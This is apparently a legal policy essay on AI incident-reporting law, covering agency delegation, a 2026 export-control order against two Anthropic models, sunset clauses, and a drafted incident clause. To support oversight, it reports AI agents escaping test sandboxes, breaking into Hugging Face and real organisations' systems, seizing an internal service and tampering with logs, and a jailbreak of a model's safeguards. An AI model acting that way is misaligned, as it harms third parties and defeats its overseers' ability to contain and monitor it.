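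A drafter can therefore no longer leave a word vague and count on an agency to settle its meaning. If a developer disputed the Commerce Department's reading of "loss of control," which the FRONTIER Act leaves undefined, a judge would decide what it means. The two definitions under CIRCIA would be harder to challenge, because the law tells CISA's director to write them. A company could still argue that the size criterion does not reflect the considerations Congress listed.

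In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. If an agency lowered a computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^23, the law would cover many more developers, and they would object that Congress had not clearly authorized the change unless the statute plainly allowed one of that size. The Court reads emergency powers closely too. In February 2026 it held that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not authorize tariffs.

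A delegation can also be unconstitutional if it is too open-ended, though this risk is mostly theoretical. The Supreme Court last struck down a statute on that ground in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a law that lets a federal agency set the size of a charge on telephone companies, because the statute gave enough guidance about what the money was for. An AI law that gave the agency a purpose and a list of factors, as CIRCIA does, would probably be upheld too.

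Companies usually have six years to challenge a federal rule. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that the six years start when the rule first harms the company that sues. An AI company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a definition that an agency adopted in 2027. Congress can avoid this by setting a short deadline for lawsuits in the statute.

### The order against Anthropic's models

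The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline also rested on a delegated power, but the Commerce Department used it within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was on general sale, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. On June 12 the government acted on the Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable's safeguards.

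At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off all of them.

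Congress had passed no law on shutting down AI models. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department had used such letters fairly often to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because the letter covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

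According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. A 2018 statute lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets it require licenses for exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation was an odd basis for the order, which also covered Canadians.

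The larger legal problem is whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules control the "release" of technology, and that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked the power to do this itself.

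Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority "plausible" and the facts "murky." The rules define technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count. This is probably the department's best argument. But the letter, which became public the day after Rozenshtein wrote, restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

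The two sides also disagree about the facts. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the technique could make a cyber weapon work. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". In the same article, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said that, in their first call, officials had asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving any details.

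Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older and weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic was judging its own product, and Commerce did not set out its evidence in the letter. If Anthropic is right, the order singled out one model for an ability that its competitors were also selling.

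Four House members put this question to Lutnick on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what standard the department had applied and whether it had skipped a public notice process the 2018 statute requires. Two of the four, Obernolte and Lieu, introduced their competing AI bills five weeks later.

Commerce eased the order on June 26 by letting more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, and withdrew it on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week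 government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce."

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Even a quick lawsuit would have had trouble finishing in the 18 days the order lasted. The 2018 statute also exempts most export decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review.

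The power therefore remains available. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that companies now know the department has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and argued that they did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies when it should write rules that apply to everyone.

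The best defense of the order is its speed. If the weakness had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, a rule made in the ordinary way would have arrived years too late, as CIRCIA's probably will for the next attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline. But a department that acts within hours can still publish its reasons a week later and apply the same test to other companies. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments," but it wanted a statute with a fair and open process. Export controls would also be a poor tool against an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents had no foreign customers and the company could have continued the test with American staff.

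### Which way the agency may move a threshold

Legislatures can shape a delegation in ways that would have changed both cases, such as by choosing whether an agency may raise a threshold, lower it, or do either. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases, while the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security widen or narrow its coverage. A law could also allow only decreases.

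If an agency could only raise a computing threshold, it could exempt ordinary models that have come to exceed it but could not cover dangerous ones below it. If it could only lower the threshold, the law would eventually cover hundreds of unremarkable models, and companies would fight the original bill harder because they could expect no relief later.

An agency that can both widen and narrow a definition can correct it whether it covers too much or too little, but lobbying will probably push the agency toward narrower coverage, because the companies a law covers know who they are and the future victims of a model it misses do not. The Federal Reserve used its discretion to narrow coverage in 2019, when it removed the foreign-exposure trigger that would have covered Silicon Valley Bank.

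It seems better to let the burden of a duty determine whether an agency needs evidence to widen it or to narrow it. The agency could widen a duty to file short reports fairly freely but would have to publish evidence before narrowing it. For expensive duties such as yearly audits, it would have to publish evidence before widening them. Congress could also set a lower limit, perhaps 10^24 operations, which would answer the objection from *West Virginia v. EPA* and let small developers know how far the agency could extend the duties. That limit would also become outdated within about two to four years if the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold to tenfold a year.

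### Letting the agency redefine the incident

Agencies can usually revise thresholds before they can revise the definition of an incident, although the definition is what failed in SB 53. Roll Call reported that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves CISA to decide which incidents count, but the posted text does not require the agency to update that definition.

An agency that widened the Kill Switch Act's single definition of an incident would also widen its own emergency power, which is a good reason for caution. The risk is much smaller when the definition triggers only a report, as in SB 53. A legislature could let the agency add new kinds of reportable event while keeping the conditions for emergency orders in the statute.

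The agency would also need enough expertise to write the definitions well. CISA has handled cyber incidents for years and still received hundreds of comments on its definitions. A state emergency office that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes would probably need outside help.

### Interim rules and automatic defaults

CIRCIA would have worked sooner if Congress had included a definition that applied until CISA replaced it. From 2022, even a crude definition limited to attacks that stopped operations at the largest companies in a few sectors would have covered another attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline. Agencies can sometimes issue interim rules without waiting for comments, but they generally need to show a good reason, and a court may reject it.

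A strict default in the meantime would also give companies a reason to press the agency to finish. Under CIRCIA, by contrast, each missed deadline spared them the cost of reporting. Congress tried a strict default in a 1984 law on hazardous waste, which automatically banned burying certain wastes if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. The agency largely met the deadlines. But an agency satisfied with a strict default may never replace it, which would leave in place any mistakes Congress made in a hurry.

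### Approval by the legislature

Legislators could instead keep the power to reject an agency's definition. Congress cannot cancel an agency's rule by a vote of one or both chambers alone, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that such a vote must go to the president like any other bill. Since 1996 Congress has had a fast procedure for overturning new rules, but the president still has to sign, so it is used mostly after a change of administration, when the new president dislikes the previous one's rules. The procedure also works poorly for definitions that need frequent revision, because once Congress overturns a rule, the agency may not issue it again in "substantially the same form" without a new law.

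A stricter design would keep a rule from taking effect until Congress approves it. The House has passed bills to require this for all major rules, but the Senate has not. For AI thresholds, this requirement would bring back the delay that delegation was meant to avoid. British ministers often need Parliament's approval to change a threshold by regulation. Parliament almost never refuses, so the step is quick but a weak check.

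It would be more useful to require Congress's approval only when an agency wants to narrow a reporting duty. If Congress failed to act, companies would keep filing reports that may have become unnecessary. Companies would also have to argue for the change before a public vote, not only in private meetings with White House reviewers.

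## Sunset clauses and scheduled review

Congress can also commit itself to revisiting a law by including a sunset clause, under which all or part of the law lapses on a set date unless Congress renews it. For a law passed soon after an incident, this should let legislators act on what they know at the time and vote again when they know more.

### The case for an expiry date

Romano proposed sunsets at the end of her article on Sarbanes-Oxley. She thought it pointless to ask Congress to wait for better evidence, because members facing an election have to act in a crisis. She wanted emergency financial laws to include, by convention, a review after the markets had settled and the courts had dealt with the wrongdoers. Otherwise, she feared, mistakes could last for decades. Her example was the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Congress took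 more than sixty years to repeal it, and she held it partly responsible for the bank failures of the 1980s. Three years after her article appeared, many people were blaming the repeal for the 2008 crisis, so waiting does not guarantee agreement about what a law did.

She also considered who should carry out the review. Congress has little time, and a rule on audit committees is harder to judge than a spending program. The SEC could review the law after three or four years. It would have to collect the academic research, and the law would lapse unless the agency recommended renewal. But an agency will seldom recommend ending its own powers, so she thought an outside committee of academics, business representatives and investors would judge more objectively.

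In a later essay, *Regulating in the Dark*, Romano added that regulators should be able to exempt some companies and run small experiments, according to the abstract that Blackman reproduces. Exemptions and experiments would give reviewers a basis for comparison, which researchers studying Sarbanes-Oxley mostly lacked. Her 2014 postscript, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, describes a recurring pattern in which Congress legislates in a crisis, adopts ready-made solutions, and then finds the result very hard to change.

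Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein, who also wanted sunsets, explained that companies don't push harder for repeal because they learn to live with the extra costs and there is no "deregulatory panic" to prompt it. They recommended the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that followed September 11, as a better model than Sarbanes-Oxley because some of its most disputed provisions had expiry dates. Michael Oxley, the House sponsor of Sarbanes-Oxley, later said that with "another crack at it" he would have given smaller companies more flexibility.

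Under Romano's timetable, Sarbanes-Oxley would have come up for review in July 2006, four years after it was signed. Companies had just paid their highest bills for section 404, the audit board had not yet eased its rules, and much of the evidence that reporting had improved did not yet exist. An early review will tend to make a safety law look worse than it is, because the costs appear in the first year's accounts, while the main benefit, preventing disasters, is harder to observe.

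### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, the law professor who had objected to Bainbridge's critique, thought that sunsets would help industry at investors' expense. Investors are numerous and scattered, and each has little at stake, so they rarely organize. The economist Mancur Olson called such people a "latent group." Smaller, better-funded interest groups normally dominate them, according to Coffee's summary of his article (*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). A major crisis interrupts this dominance because ambitious politicians then find it worthwhile to organize investors. On this view, industry is strongest in the calm period when Romano wanted Congress to reconsider the law, and an expiry date would make the law's supporters win again without the crisis that helped them before.

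The dispute became personal. Coffee called Romano, Bainbridge and Ribstein the "Tea Party Caucus" of their field. Romano replied in a footnote that this would have been funny if Coffee had not meant it. The law and economics blog Truth on the Market (2011) reproduced the footnote.

Jacob Gersen's article *Temporary Legislation* (2007) compares repealing a permanent law with renewing a temporary one. Repeal normally takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, so a permanent law's defenders need to hold only one of the three. When a temporary law expires, its supporters must win all three again to keep it. Gersen nevertheless favored temporary laws for newly recognized risks, because legislators start out knowing little and can learn a lot before they vote again. Temporary laws also shift power from the executive to Congress, since an agency that wants to keep its authority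 has to ask Congress to renew it.

### What happened to three expiring laws

The record of actual renewals is mixed. The count below covers three laws that Congress passed after attacks or large thefts of data.

| Law | Renewals | Text changed | Only the date changed | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three surveillance provisions from 2001 and 2004 | 9 | 2 | 7 | One day in 2015; ended in March 2020 |
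| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (2002) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 days in January 2015 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | 3 | 0 | 3 | Six weeks in 2025; four days in 2026 |

*Surveillance.* Two of the expiring provisions came from the PATRIOT Act. Section 215 let the government obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation, and section 206 allowed wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone. A 2004 law added the "lone wolf" provision, which allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a foreign group. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions, not including a five-week extension that Congress passed in February 2006.

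The first expiry date worked much as Butler and Ribstein said. In March 2006 Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's expiring provisions permanent but kept an expiry date on the most disputed ones. It also rewrote section 215 so that the government had to state facts showing that the records it wanted were relevant, and a senior FBI official had to approve requests for library, medical and similar records.

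Two months later a secret court accepted that the phone records of nearly everyone in the country were "relevant" under the new wording. Congress extended the provision in 2010 and 2011 without changing it, and many members did not know about the program when they voted. They learned of it in 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave to journalists. The leak allowed critics to use the next expiry date, in June 2015, to make Congress end the bulk collection.

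Congress kept the lone wolf provision in all nine renewals, although the Justice Department repeatedly told lawmakers that it had never used the provision. Congress voted on the three provisions as a package, so an unused one could be renewed along with the others.

The powers expired in March 2020, though Congress had not decided to end them. The House had passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms. The Senate instead passed a 77-day extension without reforms, and the House left town without voting on it, according to EFF (2020), a digital rights group. Even after the powers expired, the government could still use them in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

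*Terrorism insurance.* After September 11, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged a great deal for it. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act promised that the government would share very large losses, though no attack has yet led to a payment. Congress meant the program to last three years, but it now runs to the end of 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) reports that the 2015 renewal raised the total annual losses at which the government starts to pay from $100 million to $200 million, and cut its share from 85% to 80%. Insurers wanted the program to continue, so the expiry date let Congress ask for these changes in return.

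The original act covered only foreign terrorism, so it fitted September 11 but would have excluded an attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which an American carried out. Congress removed the word "foreign" in the 2007 renewal. This is the best example in the three laws of a scheduled review correcting a definition before it missed another incident. When two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, the program did not pay because eligible insured losses were under the $5 million minimum, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2022). That is hardly a miss, since Congress created the program for losses that insurers could not bear themselves.

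In 2014 the renewal stalled because one retiring senator, Tom Coburn, objected to an unrelated section on licensing insurance agents. This year both chambers have passed seven-year extensions. The House version would also raise the $5 million minimum to $10 million from 2029, while the Senate version would change only the date.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. It expired after ten years, on September 30, 2025. On November 12, Congress revived it until the end of January, changing only the expiration date (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). A February renewal extended it through September 2026 and applied retroactively to cover the gaps, but changed nothing else (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act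 of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, 2026). In September, a stopgap funding bill extended it again, to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

The law needs another look. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) points out that the law's definitions do not expressly mention artificial intelligence, home routers, or the control systems of pipelines and dams. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of security companies, thinks the definitions could already cover much of what AI requires but would "absolutely" benefit from an update to address things like distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. He suggested renewing the current text for a medium term to give Congress time to write the update.

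But the dispute holding up renewal is over social media posts. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee in charge, will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Senior Trump administration officials want a simple extension, as do 35 business groups that asked in November for ten more years, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). In Kingdon's terms, a sunset opens a policy window on a fixed date, and people bring existing proposals to it just as they do after a disaster.

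The damage from the lapses seems modest so far. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in what companies share, though he thought the uncertainty might have deterred new participants. A lapse would probably do more damage if the law required companies to act, because they could stop doing what it required.

Five of the sixteen renewals changed the text, and only the insurance renewal of 2007 corrected the definition of the event covered. Length seems to matter, since the nine renewals of a year or less changed only the expiry date, while five of the seven longer ones changed the text. Short extensions mostly give legislators time to negotiate, so it would be unfair to count each as a failed review, but the cyber law has had only short extensions.

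### When the law regulates an industry

Coffee's argument is about laws that an industry would like to see disappear. These three laws are not a good test of it, because organized interests wanted all of them renewed. The surveillance provisions helped the FBI, and the other two helped business.

The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons was such a law and had a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to another gun bill, but then defeated the bill. The House never voted on a renewal, and the ban ended that September, much as Coffee would have expected.

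Congress authorized security rules for chemical plants in 2006, out of fear that terrorists would attack a plant or steal its chemicals. The main trade groups wanted to keep the rules, and in July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but Senator Rand Paul objected in the Senate and the program lapsed. An expiry date gives power to whoever is willing to block renewal, even if the regulated industry supports it. Large AI companies may behave more like the chemical companies than the gun makers, since OpenAI has asked California for a wider law, but one senator could still block the renewal of a federal law.

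### Expiry dates in the AI bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. According to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program for models above the 10^26 threshold. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and fines would start at $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

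The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" very broadly, to include loss of control, scheming, threats to infrastructure, serious harm to civil liberties or the job market, and attempts at any of these. The Hugging Face break-in would easily qualify. But the definition mainly determines what the department tests for, and the duties in the summary do not include reporting incidents. Testing the models' abilities would not have stopped OpenAI from restarting its own test on July 7. The bill's closest provision to that failure instructs the department to develop containment protocols.

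Seven years is a reasonable life for a program that needs time to hire staff and gather results, but it is much too long to keep the same computing threshold. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after seven years a developer could use about 5 × 10^22 operations to match a model trained with 10^26. The program could therefore miss dangerous models for years before Congress had to vote again. The bill also requires a plan for Congress within 360 days, with yearly updates, on subjects including standards, licensing and monitoring of hardware. The updates could warn Congress that the threshold was out of date, but Congress would not have to act on them.

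The June 2026 discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act instead set a three-year limit on its override of state laws on AI development. The companies, which wanted the override, would have had to persuade Congress to renew it, so Coffee's objection largely disappears. If the federal rules had missed an important incident by the time the override expired, states could have resumed enforcing their own laws, as long as they had not repealed them.

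Congress placed a similar temporary limit on the states in 1998, however, when it barred them from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. A three-year override would also be harder to review, because Congress would be comparing the federal rules with state laws that nobody had been enforcing. Even so, companies seeking a renewal would have had to defend the federal system's record in public. The July bill removed the time limit.

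### What should expire

Ending a whole law can correct a cause miss by removing a rule that addressed the wrong problem, but it is a crude method. A single expiry date for Sarbanes-Oxley would have put the ban on executive loans and the new regulator for auditors into the same vote, although only the regulator addressed what had gone wrong at Enron and WorldCom. Separate dates for separate provisions would avoid this. Expiry alone does not correct a scope miss, since a law that covers too little covers nothing after it lapses. It can only create an occasion to rewrite the definition, and Congress did so once in sixteen renewals.

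Letting one definition, or a limit within it, expire suits scope misses and later misses better. SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If California had set that condition to expire after two years, then from January 2028 developers would have to report loss of control whether or not anyone was hurt, unless they persuaded the Legislature to keep the condition. The companies would be the ones who had to return to the Legislature, and they are better able to do so. The drafter has to check that the law still works without the expired words. If a computing threshold expired without a replacement, the law might cover every developer in the state or none.

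Time limits on individual orders, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, protect a company from a mistaken or outdated order. They do not correct any of the three kinds of miss, because the government can issue an order only when the statute already covers the model and the event.

If a law must be reviewed but has no expiry date, it cannot lapse, and a single senator cannot demand concessions for letting it be renewed. The review could reveal any kind of miss, but someone still has to act on the findings. Its value also depends on what the reviewers must examine and what they are allowed to see. SB 53's annual review leaves out the definition of an incident, and the anonymized yearly summary of incident reports could leave legislators as poorly informed as the members of Congress who extended section 215 in 2011. The reviewers, at least, should see the full reports and be required to publish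 which recent incidents the law failed to cover.

A review could also start when an incident exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 did not require anyone to reconsider its reporting threshold after the state concluded that the break-in had not met it.

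## An incident clause drafted and tested

A reporting duty is easier to draft once the purpose of the reports is clear. Aviation's long-standing reporting system grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented.

### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. An event like United's, which could have caused an accident but didn't, is called a near miss.

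The FAA began collecting reports of near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the job. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report's lessons. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, and it usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, the total doesn't measure how common a problem is, though a single report can show that a problem exists.

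One company's disclosure had a similar effect in AI in July 2026. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. OpenAI's staff had seen agents getting onto the internet in late May. If a law had required OpenAI to report that, and an agency had passed on the warning, other developers could have started searching about seven weeks earlier.

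### Investigators with and without a statute

A short report is enough for a near miss, but a serious accident needs an investigator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, which left it free to criticize the department's rules. It can subpoena records and witnesses, and it publishes its findings. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so airlines have less reason to withhold information. The NTSB can't make rules itself, and in July 2026 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

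The US government tried a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021 and the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. The board was not established by statute and had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. Its best-known review, in 2024, concerned Chinese hackers who had read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and Microsoft then tied part of its executives' pay to security. A board without legal powers can evidently get results when the company cooperates.

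But in January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members by memo while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. A statute would have made the board much harder to abolish. It would not protect the members' jobs now, because the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026.

The federal government's new reporting channel for AI has the same weakness, since a later administration could drop it as easily as this one announced it. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A proposal in Congress would put an investigative board into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber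 and AI review board*).

For now, AI companies decide how much outside investigators see, and a company could refuse to let any in. OpenAI gave METR's team six days at its offices and chose the period it could study. Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous. Anthropic says it covers records from outside the period of the incidents, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks, which can be extended if both sides agree.

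### The clause

The draft below could go into a state or federal law. "Agency" means the office that receives the reports, and "frontier developer" has the same meaning as in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

1. *Incident.* An incident occurs when an AI model (a) uses or changes a computer system, account or data that the person it is working for did not mean it to reach, or (b) gets around a control meant to confine, monitor or stop it. An incident also occurs when anyone obtains a model's weights without the developer's permission. It does not matter whether anyone suffers harm.
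2. *Tests.* An event during a test is not an incident if it affected only systems that their owners had set aside for the test or had asked the tester to attack.
3. *Reports.* A frontier developer must notify the agency within 72 hours after anyone working for it, including an outside tester, learns facts that give good reason to believe an incident has occurred. It must send a full report within 30 days. The duty covers all its models, released or not. Other developers have the same duty only if the incident reached someone else's systems.
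4. *Minor incidents.* A frontier developer may put an incident in a quarterly summary instead if the incident affected only the systems of the developer or of the customer the model was working for, and gave the model neither administrator control of a system nor a network connection it was not supposed to have.
5. *Restarting.* If an incident that requires notice arose in a test, a training run or internal use, the developer must stop that activity until a reviewer from outside the company confirms in writing that the cause is fixed.
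6. *Records.* Once it learns of an incident, the developer must keep the original logs and the version of the model involved for five years, where no AI model can alter them, and must give investigators from the agency access to them.
7. *Confidentiality.* The agency must keep reports confidential but publish their lessons without names. It may not fine a company for an incident that the company reported on time. Anyone may report an incident, and no employer may punish a person for doing so.
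8. *Emergency orders.* The agency may restrict or suspend a model only if it finds in writing that the model is likely to cause death, serious injury or more than $100 million in damage unless the agency acts at once. A reported incident is neither necessary nor sufficient. An order ends after 14 days unless a court extends it.
9. *Changes.* The agency may widen or narrow the rules on incidents, tests and minor incidents. Before narrowing them, it must publish a summary of the past reports that the new wording would have left out. It may not change the rule on emergency orders.
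10. *Review.* Two years after this clause takes effect, and whenever the public learns of an incident that nobody had a duty to report, reviewers from outside the agency must study the full reports and publish what the clause missed and which reports proved useless.

### Reasons for the wording

The clause defines an incident in the statute so that the duty applies from the first day. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a proposed framework for frontier AI for relying on terms that an agency would have to define later, and pointed to the long delay in defining a reportable incident under CIRCIA. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Moran introduced in the House in June 2026, would risk a similar delay because it leaves the agency to decide which developers and capabilities are covered.

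The phrase "did not mean it to reach" covers incidents that "escaped" or "against instructions" would miss. A drafter thinking only of OpenAI's agents, which broke out of their test, would write "escaped." But Anthropic's models went through an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open on their test machines. "Against instructions" would fail too, because the tests told the models to break into a target. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. Anthropic could have argued that its model was following instructions, but it plainly did not mean the model to attack that company.

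The phrase also separates accidents from crimes. If a person uses a model to break into a bank's computers, the model has reached the system that person intended. Criminal law already covers that, and the person would not report it.

Under the clause, whether an event during a test must be reported depends on who owns the affected systems and whether they agreed to the test. Alarming behavior in a test of a model's hacking ability needs no report if it stays on machines set aside for the purpose. The exemption ends when the model touches anything else, including a shared service inside the company, so it is much narrower than the exemption in the AI Kill Switch Act. The clause also works for tests that aren't isolated from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the company's models internet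 access during a test, and the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Lawyers could dispute whether that test was "controlled," if the exemption used that word. Under the draft, Anthropic would have had to report the event once it learned of it, because the websites' owners had not offered them for testing.

The 72 hours start when anyone working for the company learns the facts. OpenAI has said that one of its teams saw agents reach the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July 5 alarm did not understand the significance of what agents had been doing on their improvised message board. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a badly organized company would have more time to report than a well-organized one.

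The reporting and emergency rules are separate because a needless report wastes a few hours, while a needless shutdown can cut off every customer, as Anthropic's did in June. The $100 million figure comes from the Kill Switch Act, and the 14 days should give a court time to hear both sides. The rule on restarting gives a milder power, which needs no order and affects no customers.

The full report should answer questions that SB 53's "short and plain statement" does not. Arnold and Llerena listed many after the break-in, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The last is probably the most useful, since somebody at OpenAI would have had to look for the May events to answer it. They would allow more time for reports on events like the break-in. That seems right for the full report, but the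 first notice should be quick, because OpenAI's agents got back online three days after the July 5 discovery.

Records need protection from the models as well as from the company. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with logs. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve records only after the government issued an emergency order, and by then the records might be gone or altered.

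### Five events

The table shows how the clause would treat the break-in and four other kinds of event.

| Event | Report? | Emergency order? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July 2026 break-in | Yes, and earlier events from late May on | No | Catch |
| A minor sandbox failure that touched nothing outside | None during a test; otherwise usually a line in a quarterly summary | No | No report, with some false alarms |
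| A jailbreak of a released model | No | Not on the known facts | Miss, if the danger was real |
| Misuse of a downloadable model by a third party | No | It would achieve nothing | Deliberate miss |
| Loss of control at a small developer | Only if it reached someone else's systems | Only if great harm was likely | Half a catch |

The first notice would have concerned agents reaching the internet during training. OpenAI's staff saw this in late May, so the notice would have been due by June 3 at the latest, more than five weeks before the break-in. OpenAI would also have had to stop the training runs involved until an outsider had checked the fix. The agents' misuse of an internal service, which staff learned of on June 27, would have required a second notice, and their takeover of that service would have required a third.

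The clause might still not have protected Hugging Face. After July 5 OpenAI closed the hole it knew about, and the agents found another. An outside reviewer who checked only the first hole would have approved the restart. A reviewer who had also read the notices from May and June would have had good reason to ask why agents kept finding ways out, but nobody can know whether that question would have delayed the test long enough.

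*A minor sandbox failure.* If an agent in a test breaks out of one layer of its sandbox onto a machine that exists only for that test, the clause requires no report. Incidents during ordinary work are harder to classify. OpenAI described several incidents in July that it rated low in severity. In one, an agent noticed that something it expected was missing, connected to other computers its user was running, and tried without success to reach some that belonged to colleagues. This incident would be a line in a quarterly summary, and most readers would learn nothing from it.

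Some false alarms would be more burdensome. If an agent doing routine work gave itself administrator control of a disposable machine, the company would have to file a notice within 72 hours and find an outside reviewer before continuing. The agency could exempt such machines by rule, but until then, companies would have to report trivial events and pay for reviews of them.

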